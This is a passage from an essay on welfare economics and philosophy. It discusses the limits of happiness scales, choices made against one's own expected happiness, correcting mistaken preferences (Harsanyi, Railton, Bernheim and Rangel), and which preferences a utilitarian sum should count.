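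I therefore trust reports of strong, short sensations much more than reports of mild moods. Unfortunately, a town choosing between a pool and a bus route mostly needs to know about mild moods on ordinary days.

### What a scale from 0 to 10 can support

Even a person who knows exactly how she feels has to turn the feeling into a number. Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* calls the way she does this her reporting function. Researchers can add and compare the answers only if this function is linear, so that each step on the scale is an equal change in feeling. The points on the scale must also mean the same thing for different people and at different times.

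*The sad truth about happiness scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) shows how much depends on the first condition. Suppose people in two towns rate themselves as "not too happy", "pretty happy" or "very happy".

| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average with scores 1, 2, 3 | Average with scores 1, 2, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North town | 10% | 70% | 20% | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| South town | 30% | 40% | 30% | 2.0 | 2.6 |

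Both sets of scores preserve the order of the answers. If the steps are equal, the north is happier on average, but if the step from pretty happy to very happy is three times as large as the other step, the south is happier. We can't tell from the answers how large the steps are.

People who give the same answer can also differ in how happy they are. One town could have more "very happy" answers and fewer "not too happy" ones than another and still be less happy on average, if its very happy people were barely happy enough to give that answer and the other town's were ecstatic. Bond and Lang find that ruling this out, without assuming anything about how happiness is distributed, requires conditions so strong that real data are unlikely ever to meet them.

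Researchers therefore usually assume a distribution. A common statistical model, ordered probit, supposes that happiness follows a bell curve in each group, and estimates the curves from the answers. But nothing in the answers fixes the units of happiness, so we could just as well replace each level h by e^h, which keeps everyone in the same order but stretches the top of the scale. If h follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the average of e^h is

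e^(μ + σ²/2).

A group can now have the higher average because its members differ more from one another. Suppose one group has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and another has a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 2. The first group is happier on the original scale. On the stretched scale, the first group's average is e^1.5 (about 4.5) and the second group's is e^1.8 (about 6.0). If the group with the higher mean also has the higher variance, stretching the bottom of the scale can reverse the order too. Some stretch of the scale can reverse the ranking unless the two variances are exactly equal.

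Bond and Lang reversed the standard results in nine well-known areas of happiness research, using transformations they consider plausible. A companion paper, also called *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, lists findings that did not follow from people's answers alone, including findings about age, marriage and children, disability, and inflation and unemployment.

One reply is that the steps on the scale don't have to be exactly equal. *A Happy Probability* (2024) argues that researchers should ask how close the scale comes to being cardinal. In the example of the two towns, the order changes only if the upper step is more than twice as large as the lower one. Someone with good reason to think the steps are roughly equal can still conclude that the north is happier, though Bond and Lang's proof shows that this assumption needs evidence.

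To find such evidence, Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, compared people's satisfaction in one year with what happened to them the next. They followed tens of thousands of people in the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, in some cases for more than thirty years. Less satisfied people were more likely to move house, leave their partner, change jobs or go to hospital. Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive* reports that people who rated their job 6 out of 7 had only a 10% chance of quitting.

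In nine of twelve comparisons, one for each country and type of event, a single satisfaction rating predicted the event better than a set of facts about the person, including income, education, employment and marital status. Most of the margins were small. For separations in Germany, for example, the model with the rating explained 15.4% of the variation and the model with the facts explained 15.1%. Both models also included age, the year and each person's usual behaviour. The facts predicted better for moving house in Australia, and for hospital stays in Australia and the United Kingdom.

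The graphs matter more for Bond and Lang's objection. The chance of leaving fell in nearly a straight line as satisfaction rose, though Kaiser and Oswald say the relationship is not strictly linear. Among the British graphs, those for couples who separated were the least straight. If each step in reported satisfaction reduces the chance of leaving by the same amount, perhaps each step also represents the same change in how people feel.

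The last inference also assumes that equal changes in feeling cause equal changes in the chance of leaving. If a worker hardly thinks about quitting until she is miserable, a straight-line relationship between ratings and the chance of leaving would mean that the steps on the scale are unequal. The ratings are also about satisfaction with a job or a home, so a low rating may partly express a wish to leave. That would make it useful as a stated preference, but a hedonist needs to know how the person feels.

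Another reply uses the time people take to answer. *Happy Times* (Liu and Netzer, 2023) proposes that people answer faster when their happiness is far from the line between two answers. In an online experiment, the researchers asked some people a follow-up question that let them say they were "very happy" or "very unhappy". Those who did had answered the first question significantly faster than those who didn't.

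Response times can therefore provide information that the answers leave out. Suppose 60% of a group slowly answer that they are happy, and 40% quickly answer that they are unhappy. If speed depends on distance from the line between happy and unhappy in the same way on both sides, the unhappy minority is further from the line than the happy majority, so the group's average may be on the unhappy side. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) works out more generally what response times can reveal, including about willingness to pay and the strength of preferences.

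But people also hesitate for other reasons, such as reading slowly or being distracted. In the basic analysis, whether people gave the extreme answer explained less than half a percent of the variation in their response times. A link this weak may be enough to compare two large groups, but a council could learn very little from it about one resident.

The second condition, that everyone uses the scale the same way, has even less support. Bond and Lang's tests consistently rejected it. The economist Daniel Benjamin told UCLA Anderson Review that the core problem with happiness data is that people interpret the questions differently. When people are asked how happy they are "taking all things together", one may think of her whole life and another only of what is affecting her now.

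Researchers can avoid part of this problem by comparing people with themselves. Kaiser and Oswald checked whether someone who was less satisfied than usual was also more likely than usual to leave, and found much the same pattern. If one person always adds a point to her answers, the extra point cancels out in this comparison. But a utilitarian sum also requires a one-point change in her answers to mean the same change in feeling as it does for other people, and this comparison does not check that.

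### Choosing against one's own expected happiness

If people always chose what they expected to make them happiest, it might matter less whether the council asked about choices or happiness. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) tested this with 2,699 people in the United States. One question compared a job paying $80,000 a year, with time for 7.5 hours of sleep a night, to a job paying $140,000, with unusual hours and time for only 6 hours of sleep. People said which job would make them happier or more satisfied, and which they would choose.

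| Who answered | Same job both times | Happier with more sleep, would choose the money | Happier with the money, would choose more sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in a Denver waiting room | 87% | 12% | 1% |
| Representative sample, by telephone | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| Students at Cornell University | 75% | 23% | 1% |

The student figures leave out the 8% who expected to be equally happy either way, and do not add up to 100% because of rounding.

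Across all thirteen scenarios, the two answers agreed 83% of the time. As a check, the researchers included a choice between an apple and an orange, where little besides enjoyment mattered. Only 5% of the students who expected a difference chose the fruit they thought they would enjoy less. But when the choice was between following their interests and pursuing a more practical career, 35% thought they would be happier following their interests but would still choose the career, while only 3% did the reverse.

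In all seven scenarios where one option offered more money, people favoured the money more when they chose than when they predicted their happiness, a pattern too one-sided to come from random mistakes.

Asking the same person both questions may have exaggerated the gap, because people may have felt that two questions called for different answers. When Benjamin and colleagues put the questions to separate groups, the average gap between the share who would choose an option and the share who expected to be happier with it fell from 10.8 to 7.4 percentage points. The wording also mattered. In Denver, people's two answers disagreed 11% of the time when the question was about life satisfaction, compared with 17% for each of two questions about happiness.

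To find out what else people cared about, the researchers asked the students how each option would affect eleven other parts of life, such as their health, social life and family's happiness. Expected happiness alone explained 38% of the variation in choices within each scenario. The other eleven together explained 21%, and all twelve explained 41%. After the person's own happiness, the strongest influences were a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status, in that order, but each had a much smaller effect.

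For someone who counts satisfied preferences, this means that happiness surveys leave something out. This omission can also distort the prices economists calculate from the surveys. Suppose surveys show that a nearby bus route raises life satisfaction by 0.1 points, and an extra €1,000 a year raises it by 0.05. The route then appears to be worth €2,000 a year. But if money counts for more in people's choices than in their satisfaction, they would only be willing to pay less than that.

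Someone who counts only feelings could say instead that the students were choosing badly. Benjamin and colleagues mention lay rationalism, the theory that people give too little weight to how an option will feel and too much to things they can easily count, such as salaries. The survey can't show which reading is correct, because a student who knowingly gives up some happiness for a sense of purpose would answer the same way as one who is too impressed by a number. All the choices were also hypothetical.

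The students were also only predicting their happiness, which people are often bad at. In two experiments that Kahneman and colleagues describe, participants could not predict how their liking for ice cream, low-fat yogurt or music would change over a week of repeated exposure. Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, give two general reasons for such errors. People underestimate how far they will get used to new circumstances, and they exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about. A student who has just read a question about sleep may overestimate how much an extra hour and a half would do for her. If she takes the better-paid job, she may be no less happy, but someone would have to ask her how she feels once she is working there to find out.

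## Correcting preferences that rest on mistakes

People can be wrong about what will cure them, just as they can about what will make them happy. Harsanyi imagines a man named Ron who has severe pneumonia. Medicine A would work best, but Ron chooses medicine B because he thinks it is the best, though it does nothing for his type of pneumonia. An economist who watched him choose, or asked him which he preferred, would give B the higher utility. A utilitarian who used those utilities would count it as a gain for Ron to get B instead of A.

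Harsanyi therefore separates two preferences. Ron's actual preference is the one he shows by what he says and does. His informed preference is the one he would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it. Ron's actual preference for B is mistaken because it disagrees with his informed preference for A. Harsanyi thinks a utilitarian should count the informed preference.

This correction does not change Ron's aims. On Harsanyi's account, a considered preference depends on what a person assumes about each option and on her attitudes, which determine how much each feature matters to her. Ron wants to get well and assumes that B will cure him. If we correct that assumption and keep his wish to get well, he prefers A. Two people with all the facts can still disagree, because their attitudes may differ.

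Harsanyi also leaves out preferences that are not genuine, which he calls spurious. For example, some people compulsively wash their hands, against what they really want. Other people pretend to like something fashionable until they believe it themselves.

Addiction is harder, because an addict may know all the facts and still take the drug. Harsanyi goes by the person's own careful judgment. If an addict has thought it over and decided he would be better off without the drug, that is his informed preference, even if he seldom resists the urge. Asking a doctor for help is evidence that he means it. If he instead decides on reflection to keep taking it, Harsanyi accepts that too, and expects most dying patients to make that choice about their painkillers.

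### Estimating an informed preference

Nobody can observe what Ron would want if he knew more, but Harsanyi gives two ways to estimate it. The first uses Ron's other preferences. If A has important advantages by Ron's own standards and no significant drawbacks, and he doesn't know this, we can be fairly sure he would choose A if he did.

The second uses the preferences of people who know more. Suppose most people who know about some benefit, from their own or others' experience, value it highly, but one man has no interest in it. Harsanyi would assume that the man would value it about as much as they do if he were better informed. He makes an exception for people who could not take full advantage of the benefit, such as someone who finds it very hard to make or keep friends.

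The first method is safer because the second relies on other people's attitudes as well as their knowledge, and Harsanyi himself says that well-informed people can have different attitudes. A man may have had several good friends and found that he would rather spend his evenings alone. If we used the second method, we would override his preference unless we treated his indifference as a disability. The second method works best where attitudes hardly vary, as with wanting to recover from pneumonia.

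Both methods also depend on what the corrector knows. Harsanyi admits that a corrector can only use the best information she has, which may be wrong, so two correctors can reach different conclusions about the same man. If Ron estimated his own informed preference, he would conclude that it was B.

Many mistakes are too small to be worth correcting. Harsanyi's example is a man who drinks coffee every morning and has tried few other drinks. He might like another drink better, but he would probably gain little by finding out, and his habit saves him from deciding each day.

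### Therapy or an ideal adviser

Ron wants B only as a means of getting well. Regan (1985), in *On Preferences and Promises*, asks whether we should also correct what people want for its own sake. In one of his cases, Jones wants to go to Chicago to see his friend Brown, not knowing that Brown has moved to Los Angeles. Jones's case is like Ron's, because he wants to go to Chicago only as a means of seeing Brown. In the other case, an artist longs to achieve something in her art, but she acquired this ambition as a child through a misunderstanding about how to please her parents. She no longer wants success as a means to anything, so it is less clear that she is making a mistake.

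The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test that could count against the artist's ambition. In what he called cognitive psychotherapy, a person repeatedly pictures, as vividly as possible, what would happen if she satisfied a desire and what would happen if she didn't. Brandt calls the desire rational if it survives this process. If the artist went through it and her ambition faded, Brandt would call it irrational.

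Harsanyi rejects Brandt's view that a preference is rational if it survives therapy. An addict's craving might survive, and Brandt would then have to call it rational even if the addict had concluded that he would be better off without it. Harsanyi sees no reason why a psychological procedure should overrule the addict's own judgment. If the therapy fails, the addict can still try medication or hypnosis.

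Regan raises a problem for both of them. Suppose the artist would give up her ambition after therapy, but she has not had the therapy and still wants to succeed. Regan asks what good it would do her to satisfy the preference she would have and disappoint the one she has. The obvious answer is that people enjoy life more when they act on better-informed preferences. Regan replies that they may not, because the new preferences could be harder to satisfy. The answer also makes enjoyment what matters, but philosophers turned to preferences because they thought enjoyment was not enough, so they cannot use it to decide which preferences count.

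This objection is much stronger for the artist than for Ron. Giving Ron medicine A satisfies his existing wish to get well. A cautious corrector could therefore limit herself to correcting errors about what an option is or leads to. But, as Regan points out, she must then accept people's ultimate aims even if they came from ignorance or from domination by someone else.

Peter Railton proposed another account, which asks what a fully informed version of a person, acting as her adviser, would want for her actual self. Asking what she would want for herself if she knew everything would overlook needs that come from her ignorance. A lost tourist needs a map, for example, but would have no use for one if she knew everything. The adviser knows that the tourist is lost, so she wants the tourist to have the map. She could also want an addict to get treatment, whether or not picturing the consequences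 would weaken his craving, and she might want the artist to keep her ambition if losing it would leave her miserable. According to Fumagalli, even Railton's critic David Sobel called this approach "a step in the right direction".

### Caviar and unfamiliar lives

James Griffin, a philosopher whose views are close to Harsanyi's, described a man who dislikes caviar but would love it once he had trained his palate. Griffin suggested that the man's informed preferences favour caviar. If so, Harsanyi's theory seems to assign a high utility to serving him caviar tonight, even though he would not enjoy it.

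Harsanyi replies that Griffin has described the options too loosely. The man's informed preferences rank eating caviar with a trained palate high and eating it with an untrained one low. Tonight he can eat it only with an untrained palate. Railton's adviser would agree, since she would be choosing for a man who cannot yet enjoy caviar. Whether he should train his palate is a separate question, which depends on how long that would take and what else he could do with the time.

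The man could settle that question by training his palate and comparing, but comparing whole lives is much harder. Sobel and another philosopher, Connie Rosati, argue that no single adviser could understand all the lives a person might lead. Suppose a woman has spent her whole life in one village. To know what her life is like for her, the adviser would have to know how it feels never to have lived anywhere else. But to compare it with life in a city, the adviser would also have to know what city life is like, and then the village would no longer feel like the only place the adviser had known.

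The adviser might live one life at a time, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. She would then be judging the lives from memory, which leads people to misjudge even a half-hour medical examination. Her personality could also bias her judgment, because a restless adviser and a placid one would remember the same village differently.

A related objection is that such an adviser might have almost nothing in common with the villager, because she would have lived thousands of lives and have an unlimited memory. Don Loeb doubts that the wishes of someone so different, even her wishes for the villager, could be relevant to the villager's good. The economist Tyler Cowen says that a self with radically different mental capacities is "a different individual altogether". Rosati adds that the villager might not accept the adviser's judgments as authoritative.

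Sarch has a different complaint. If the adviser's full information includes the correct theory of well-being, she will recommend whatever that theory says is good. We would then learn nothing about well-being by defining it as what she recommends.

### Settling for less than full information

In his 2025 defence, Fumagalli accepts that requiring full information demands too much. He calls the preferences of someone with complete information and unlimited mental abilities "ideal", and says one of Harsanyi's definitions describes preferences of this kind. He reserves "informed" for preferences that people can form from accurate information and careful thought about the options they face. These preferences can be more or less informed, and may be partly inconsistent.

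On this view, a villager thinking of moving to the city needs to know about rents, jobs and how often she could come home. She does not need to remember living in the city, and learning these facts does not make her a different person. The objections of Sobel, Rosati, Loeb and Cowen therefore do not apply to her.

Fumagalli says that satisfying well-informed and consistent preferences tends to serve people's goals better than satisfying ill-informed and inconsistent ones. Someone with false beliefs can fail to achieve his goal, as Ron does, and someone with circular preferences can lose money on a series of trades. This answers Regan's question for preferences like Ron's. It applies less well to the artist, whose goal is itself in dispute.

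Fumagalli thinks that how much information is enough can vary with the person and the choice. This is sensible, since nobody needs to study the chemistry of bread before buying a roll. But someone then has to set the standard, and a corrector who dislikes the villager's decision could always ask her to find out more. One safeguard is to set the standard before hearing what she prefers. Another is to give her the missing facts and see whether she changes her mind.

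### Keeping what all the choices agree on

Economists often deal with people who know the facts but whose choices depend on how the options are presented. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a way to rank options for such people without guessing what they would want under better conditions. The method ranks option x above option y, written x P* y, if and only if the person never chooses y when x is available.

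Suppose a canteen prints its list of desserts in alphabetical order on some days and in reverse order on others. One customer chooses as follows:

| Desserts on offer | Alphabetical order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Cake, crackers, fruit | Cake | Fruit |
| Cake, fruit | Cake | Fruit |
| Crackers, fruit | Fruit | Fruit |
| Cake, crackers | Cake | Cake |

She never takes crackers when she could have cake or fruit, so both rank above crackers. But she takes whichever of cake and fruit is listed first, so neither ranks above the other. She may not be indifferent between them, though. If she were, adding a spoonful of cream to the cake would settle her choice, but, like the free swimming lesson at the pool, it might not.

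The ranking may not cover every pair of options, but it can never be circular. Suppose fruit ranked above crackers, crackers above cake, and cake above fruit. If the canteen offered all three, fruit would rule out crackers, crackers would rule out cake, and cake would rule out fruit. She would then take nothing, which contradicts Bernheim and Rangel's assumption that she always chooses something.

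When the options include money, the gaps become ranges of amounts. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which students valued a coffee mug. Some chose between the mug and various sums of money. Others received the mug first, then said whether they would sell it back for each sum. Both groups could leave with the mug or the money, but the median value was $3.12 for the first group and $7.12 for the second.

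If one woman gave both answers, we could conclude that the mug is worth more than $2 to her and less than $8. Suppose giving her the mug costs someone else $5, and a dollar matters equally to both of them. The effect on the total is then anything from a loss of $1.88 to a gain of $2.12. Fumagalli points out that such ranges still narrow down what a person might prefer, but a utilitarian cannot decide whether to provide the mug from a range that includes both losses and gains.

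The method also requires us to decide which differences between situations matter. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if someone else chose on a person's behalf. A red car is still red if a planner picks it, so its colour is part of the option. The time at which the person decides depends on her making the choice herself, so they would treat it as part of the presentation.

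Economists can also narrow the ranges by leaving out some choices, such as those someone made while confused or manipulated. But it is often unclear which to leave out. In another study that Infante and colleagues describe, workers chose free snacks for delivery a week later. For the same delivery time, they were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, if they chose late in the afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, than if they chose after lunch.

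We could leave out the afternoon choices because hunger impairs people's judgment, or the earlier ones because people who have just eaten forget how good a Mars bar tastes when they are hungry. Bernheim and Rangel say that choices alone cannot settle disputes like this, so they would count both sets of choices and leave the snacks unranked.

The method never overrules a person's choices unless we leave some of them out, so it does not help Ron if he takes B every time. Bernheim later offered a definition of a mistake, quoted by Fumagalli, that could justify leaving out such choices. A person's choice is a mistake if it depends on a view of the options that contradicts the information available to him, and he would have chosen something else without that error. We can therefore ignore Ron's choice if his doctor told him that A was better and he mixed up the names, but not if that information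 was unavailable to him. Harsanyi would correct Ron even then, because he uses the corrector's information rather than Ron's.

### Modelling the mistake itself

The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin argue that choices alone cannot identify a person's preferences. They add a theory of how people make mistakes and use it to work out the person's preferences and mistakes together.

Suppose a coin has come up heads three times in a row. A woman will pay up to €7 for a ticket that pays €10 if the next toss is tails, but no more than €3 for one that pays €10 if it is heads. Her prices fit a person who cares about the money and believes that tails has a 70% chance because it is due. If she simply enjoyed gambling, she would probably pay more than €5, the average value of each ticket, for both. If we keep her interest in money and correct the chance to 50%, each ticket is worth €5 to her.

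We have to assume that she bets only to win money. If the tickets were for two football teams, she might pay €7 for one and €3 for the other because she would enjoy winning with her own team. The same prices would then reflect her taste, not a mistake. This is again the problem of separating beliefs from preferences.

Other economists model attention. Suppose eye tracking shows that the canteen customer reads the whole list when fruit comes first, but stops at cake when cake comes first. Then she compared the two desserts only on the days she chose fruit, so she probably prefers fruit. But if she always stops at the first dessert she likes, we can't tell from her choices which of the two she prefers.

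In *Preferences versus opportunities*, Fumagalli (2022) calls methods like these model-based and contrasts them with Bernheim and Rangel's model-less method. A model-based method can rank options that Bernheim and Rangel would leave unranked, but its ranking is only as reliable as its model.

### Is there a consistent chooser underneath?

Infante and colleagues object to the idea behind many of these corrections, which is to purify preferences, a term they take from Hausman. An economist who purifies preferences treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and tries to recover the preferences the person would have acted on if she had reasoned correctly. Infante and colleagues say this pictures a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. They argue that economists explain the shell's errors in detail, but not how the agent inside thinks or why we should believe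 it exists.

They mainly criticize Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the idea of nudging people towards better choices. Thaler and Sunstein want to make people better off "as judged by themselves". They say that people often make decisions they would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited mental abilities and complete self-control. But they also say that when the layout of a cafeteria changes what customers take, the customers lack well-formed preferences. It is then unclear whose judgment the cafeteria's director should follow.

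Infante and colleagues accept that people sometimes make clear mistakes. In some energy markets, suppliers sell the same product at different prices, and customers faced with complicated tariffs often fail to choose the cheapest. We can safely assume they would rather pay less. But there is no similar standard for choosing between cake and fruit, because knowing what is in each dessert doesn't determine how much to want it. A customer could know everything about both and reason perfectly, and still want whichever one she read about first.

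Infante and colleagues also discuss a well-known puzzle about gambles, the Allais paradox, in which people choose between Gambles 1 and 2, and then between Gambles 3 and 4:

| | Chance of $2,500,000 | Chance of $500,000 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Gamble 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Gamble 3 | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| Gamble 4 | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Many people choose Gamble 1 and then Gamble 4. No von Neumann–Morgenstern utility fits both choices. Suppose that winning nothing has utility 0, winning $2,500,000 has utility 1, and winning $500,000 has utility u. Choosing Gamble 1 over Gamble 2 means that

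u > 0.10 + 0.89u, so u > 10/11.

Choosing Gamble 4 over Gamble 3 means that

0.10 > 0.11u, so u < 10/11.

To make such a person consistent, we have to change one of her choices, and the theory gives us no way to pick which one. A utilitarian needs to know, because that determines whether $500,000 gives her more or less than ten elevenths of the utility of $2,500,000.

Defenders of purification reply that they don't need to assume an inner agent. Fumagalli says his conditions apply to the preferences themselves, not to the process that produces them. *The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a similar defence by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. Similarly, an editor can correct a sentence without supposing that the writer already had the correct version in mind.

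This answers the charge of bad psychology, but it does not tell us which correction to make, just as an editor can often fix a sentence in several ways that may differ in meaning. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* presents the difficulty as an impossibility result. One way to see the conflict is that if a person's choices depend on context and determine what is good for her, then what is good for her also depends on context. To avoid this conclusion, an economist has to disregard some of the person's choices.

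Fumagalli's best reply is that people can often choose the correction themselves. He cites experiments in which people with circular preferences were willing to change them when they saw the problem. Someone who sees why her choices among the four gambles conflict may decide to change one of them. Or she may say that she values certainty and keep both choices, in which case we have little reason to call either one a mistake.

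Some of the disagreement was also about whether Hausman supported purification. Infante and colleagues had presented him as a supporter, but acknowledged in *'On the Econ within'* (2016) that he did not fully endorse it.

Robert Sugden, one of the three, thinks economists should stop correcting preferences and instead ask how many opportunities people have to get whatever they might want, whether or not their wants are consistent. In *Preferences versus opportunities*, Fumagalli objects that people often choose to limit their own opportunities, for example to protect themselves from an addiction. He also points out that Sugden can compare two sets of options only if one contains everything in the other. Sugden's method therefore can't rank a town with a pool and no bus route against a town with a bus route and no pool, so it would give a utilitarian no number for choosing between them.

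### Telling a mistake from an unusual taste

Harsanyi suggests that the more pointless and incomprehensible someone's behaviour seems, the more likely it is to come from a psychological disturbance rather than an unusual preference. He applies this to the philosopher John Rawls's example of a man who spends all his time counting blades of grass. But whether behaviour seems pointless depends on the observer. For example, someone with no interest in birds may find it incomprehensible that people stand in a cold marsh all day to see one.

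A safer way to tell whether a preference rests on a mistake is to give the person the facts and see how they respond. If we tell Ron that treatment B will not cure his pneumonia and he switches to treatment A, he was making a mistake. If he understands this and still wants B, we should ask why before correcting him, since he may be afraid of a side effect of A. We can also test whether someone understands the options by asking factual questions whose answers we can check. A man who counts blades of grass because he thinks someone will pay him for it is mistaken. If he knows that nobody will pay him and still doesn't want to stop, we have found no error of fact.

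These tests work less well for self-control. An addict who asks for help gives us his own reason to discount his craving. But a worker who plans to eat an apple next week and then asks for a Mars bar when the day comes may have been weak, or he may have changed his mind. If we decide that the plan expresses what he really wants, we are favouring one of his judgments over another, and no fact about the snacks justifies that.

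Harsanyi gives an example of where correction should stop. Peter could become a mathematician or a historian, and chooses history. An observer might rightly object that he has overestimated his ability or his chances of finding a job, since Peter himself cares about those things. But if she objects that mathematics is the more valuable subject, and Peter has no wish to choose a career on that basis, she is judging him by her own preferences.

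Even a well-founded correction doesn't give anyone the right to interfere. Harsanyi would allow coercion only to prevent utterly intolerable harm to the person or serious harm to innocent bystanders. He adds that we may refuse to buy an alcoholic another drink, but we have no right to forcibly stop him from drinking.

The council choosing between a pool and a bus route faces the same limits. If the resident wants the bus route so that she can visit her brother, but the planned route does not go near his nursing home, the council can show her the map and ask again. Suppose instead that the route does stop there, and she knows the visits will be draining but still prefers the bus. If the council lowers her score for the bus because she would enjoy the pool more, it is putting her enjoyment ahead of her preference rather than correcting a mistake.

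## Deciding which preferences to count

Even if the resident is not mistaken about the bus route, she may want it only because her brother is lonely. Her preference is then more about his life than hers, and a utilitarian has to decide whether to add it to the sum.

### Wanting something besides one's own good

Amartya Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, criticized economists for overlooking such motives. He says that a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, of which the person's own well-being may be only one (quoted in *Amartya Sen's commitments*, 2012). According to Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, his argument depends on separating self-interest, sympathy and commitment. A person acts from sympathy if other people's suffering makes her suffer too. She acts from commitment if their suffering doesn't make her suffer, but she thinks it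 is wrong and is ready to do something about it.

If the resident is miserable when her brother is lonely, a visit that cheers him up also makes her feel better, but if she would feel fine staying home and visits him out of duty, she may gain nothing. In practice the two motives are hard to separate. Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, points out that people are often pained by someone's suffering partly because they already see it as a moral matter.

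Promises are a simple case of duty. Fanciullo's *On Sense and Preference* discusses Hausman's example of Jill, who would like wine with dinner but drinks water because she promised her husband to stay sober. Fanciullo calls her preference for wine genuine because it depends only on what attracts her. Her preference for water also takes her promise into account, so he calls it behavioural. Her choice reveals only the behavioural preference, but the genuine one is probably the better guide to what would benefit her.

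People also have ideals. Sobel asks whether you would rather save 10,000 acres of rain forest or get an important boost to your career. Someone could choose the forest without thinking it would benefit her more than the career boost, just as a rich person can vote for higher taxes on the rich.

Other preferences concern facts remote from the person's own life. The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger is later cured without Parfit's knowledge. If every satisfied desire made a person better off, the cure would have improved Parfit's life, and he finds that implausible.

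Finally, some preferences are malicious. In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, the law professor Howard Chang (2000) describes an example of Sen's in which a rich man has a utility of 10 and a poor man has a utility of 4. The government could tax the rich man and give the money to the poor man, which would change their utilities to 7 and 8. Or it could let the poor man torture the rich man, which might also change them to 7 and 8 because the poor man enjoys it so much. The total rises from 14 to 15 either way, so a utilitarian who looks only at the numbers has no reason to prefer the tax.

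### Counting the same good twice

Kind preferences can distort the sum too. Suppose the council has one free place at a summer camp, and two children would each gain 10 from it. One is a boy whose parents both want him to go, and the other is an orphan. If the sum also counts the parents' preferences, it favors the boy, even though the orphan would gain just as much from going.

| | The boy goes | The orphan goes |
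|---|---|---|
| The child's own gain | 10 | 10 |
| The mother's preference | 4 | 0 |
| The father's preference | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 10 |

The boy gets the place even though both children would gain equally. The boy would still get it if the orphan needed the place more and would gain 15 from it.

More generally, let g₁ be how well the first person's own life goes, and a₁ the total weight that other people's preferences give to it. If we add everything up, we get

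W = (1 + a₁)g₁ + (1 + a₂)g₂ + … + (1 + aₙ)gₙ.

The boy's *a* is 0.8 and the orphan's is 0. If everyone's *a* were the same, the extra weight would not change which outcome had the highest total, so the distortion comes from some people being loved more than others. A hated person's *a* is negative, and if it falls below −1, everything that improves that person's life lowers the total.

Counting every preference also penalizes fair-minded people. Sobel takes an example from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, in which Iago and Desdemona have to share a cake. Iago wants all of it. Desdemona would happily eat it all if it would otherwise go to waste, but she prefers equal shares because they are fair. If we split the difference between their preferred divisions, Iago gets three quarters of the cake. Maximizing the sum of utilities gives the same result if, for example, each person's utility falls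 with the square of the distance from their preferred division. This counts Iago's interests twice, because Desdemona's preference already takes them into account.

If Desdemona is a utilitarian, she may conclude that a quarter is the right share for her and come to prefer it. The compromise between a quarter and nothing is then an eighth, and if she comes to prefer that, the next is a sixteenth. Kenneth Arrow, whose own theory combines people's rankings into a social one, replied to Gibbard that "penalizing altruists hardly seems reasonable". But he found it hard to state a coherent position.

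Sobel suggests giving each person the same weight and letting her choose which of her preferences it supports, once she knows how the sum works. Desdemona could then ask for the whole cake and leave fairness to the sum. Sobel admits that people might misstate their preferences to get their way. The proposal would also let someone use his weight to support a grudge, and it only partly helps the orphan, because the parents could still use their weight to support their son, though they would have less left for themselves.

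Whether the parents' numbers count the boy's gain a second time depends on what they measure. If they measure only how strongly the parents want him to go, the sum counts something that happens to him as a gain for them. But if the parents will be happier, their happiness is separate from his, and a hedonist has to count it. Hedonists therefore cannot defend the orphan by objecting to double counting.

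The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that leaving out the parents' preferences would be "undercounting", because other people would have all of theirs counted. Chang agrees that the charge of double counting assumes what it is meant to prove, since we will see the parents' preferences as an illegitimate extra only if we already think they should not count. The camp example shows that the total can favour a child for being loved, but calling that unfair requires a further moral judgment.

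### Counting only desires about one's own life

Parfit considers what he calls the Success Theory, which counts only a person's desires about his own life. On this theory, the stranger's cure does not benefit the person who wanted it. But if a person wants not to be deceived, deceiving him is bad for him even if he never finds out.

It can be hard to tell whether a preference is about one's own life. Parfit imagines an exile who cannot communicate with his children and wants their lives to go well. He argues that this desire is not really about the exile's own life, even if the exile describes it as wanting to live the life of someone whose children do well. When Parfit cuts his cheek while shaving, it becomes true that Confucius lived on a planet where this later happened, but nothing has happened to Confucius. Similarly, if an avalanche kills one of the exile's children and he never hears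 of it, his own life is no worse. But if the children's lives go badly because of how he raised them, his life is worse, since he wanted to be a successful parent.

Many parents would reject the claim about the avalanche. The restriction also leaves out much of what surveys of non-use value are meant to measure, because someone can want a distant wilderness to survive without wanting anything for her own life.

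Mark Overvold proposed a more exact test, under which a desire counts only if what the person wants could not happen unless she existed at the time. The resident's desire to visit her brother passes, but her desire that he be happy fails. The desire of the woman with the sandwich also passes if she wants to give it away herself, even though doing so does not benefit her.

Harsanyi calls the restriction sensible but doubts that we need it. He thinks a sensible person will give remote matters such low priority that they will hardly affect her utility. This seems wrong for anyone who would choose the rain forest over her career.

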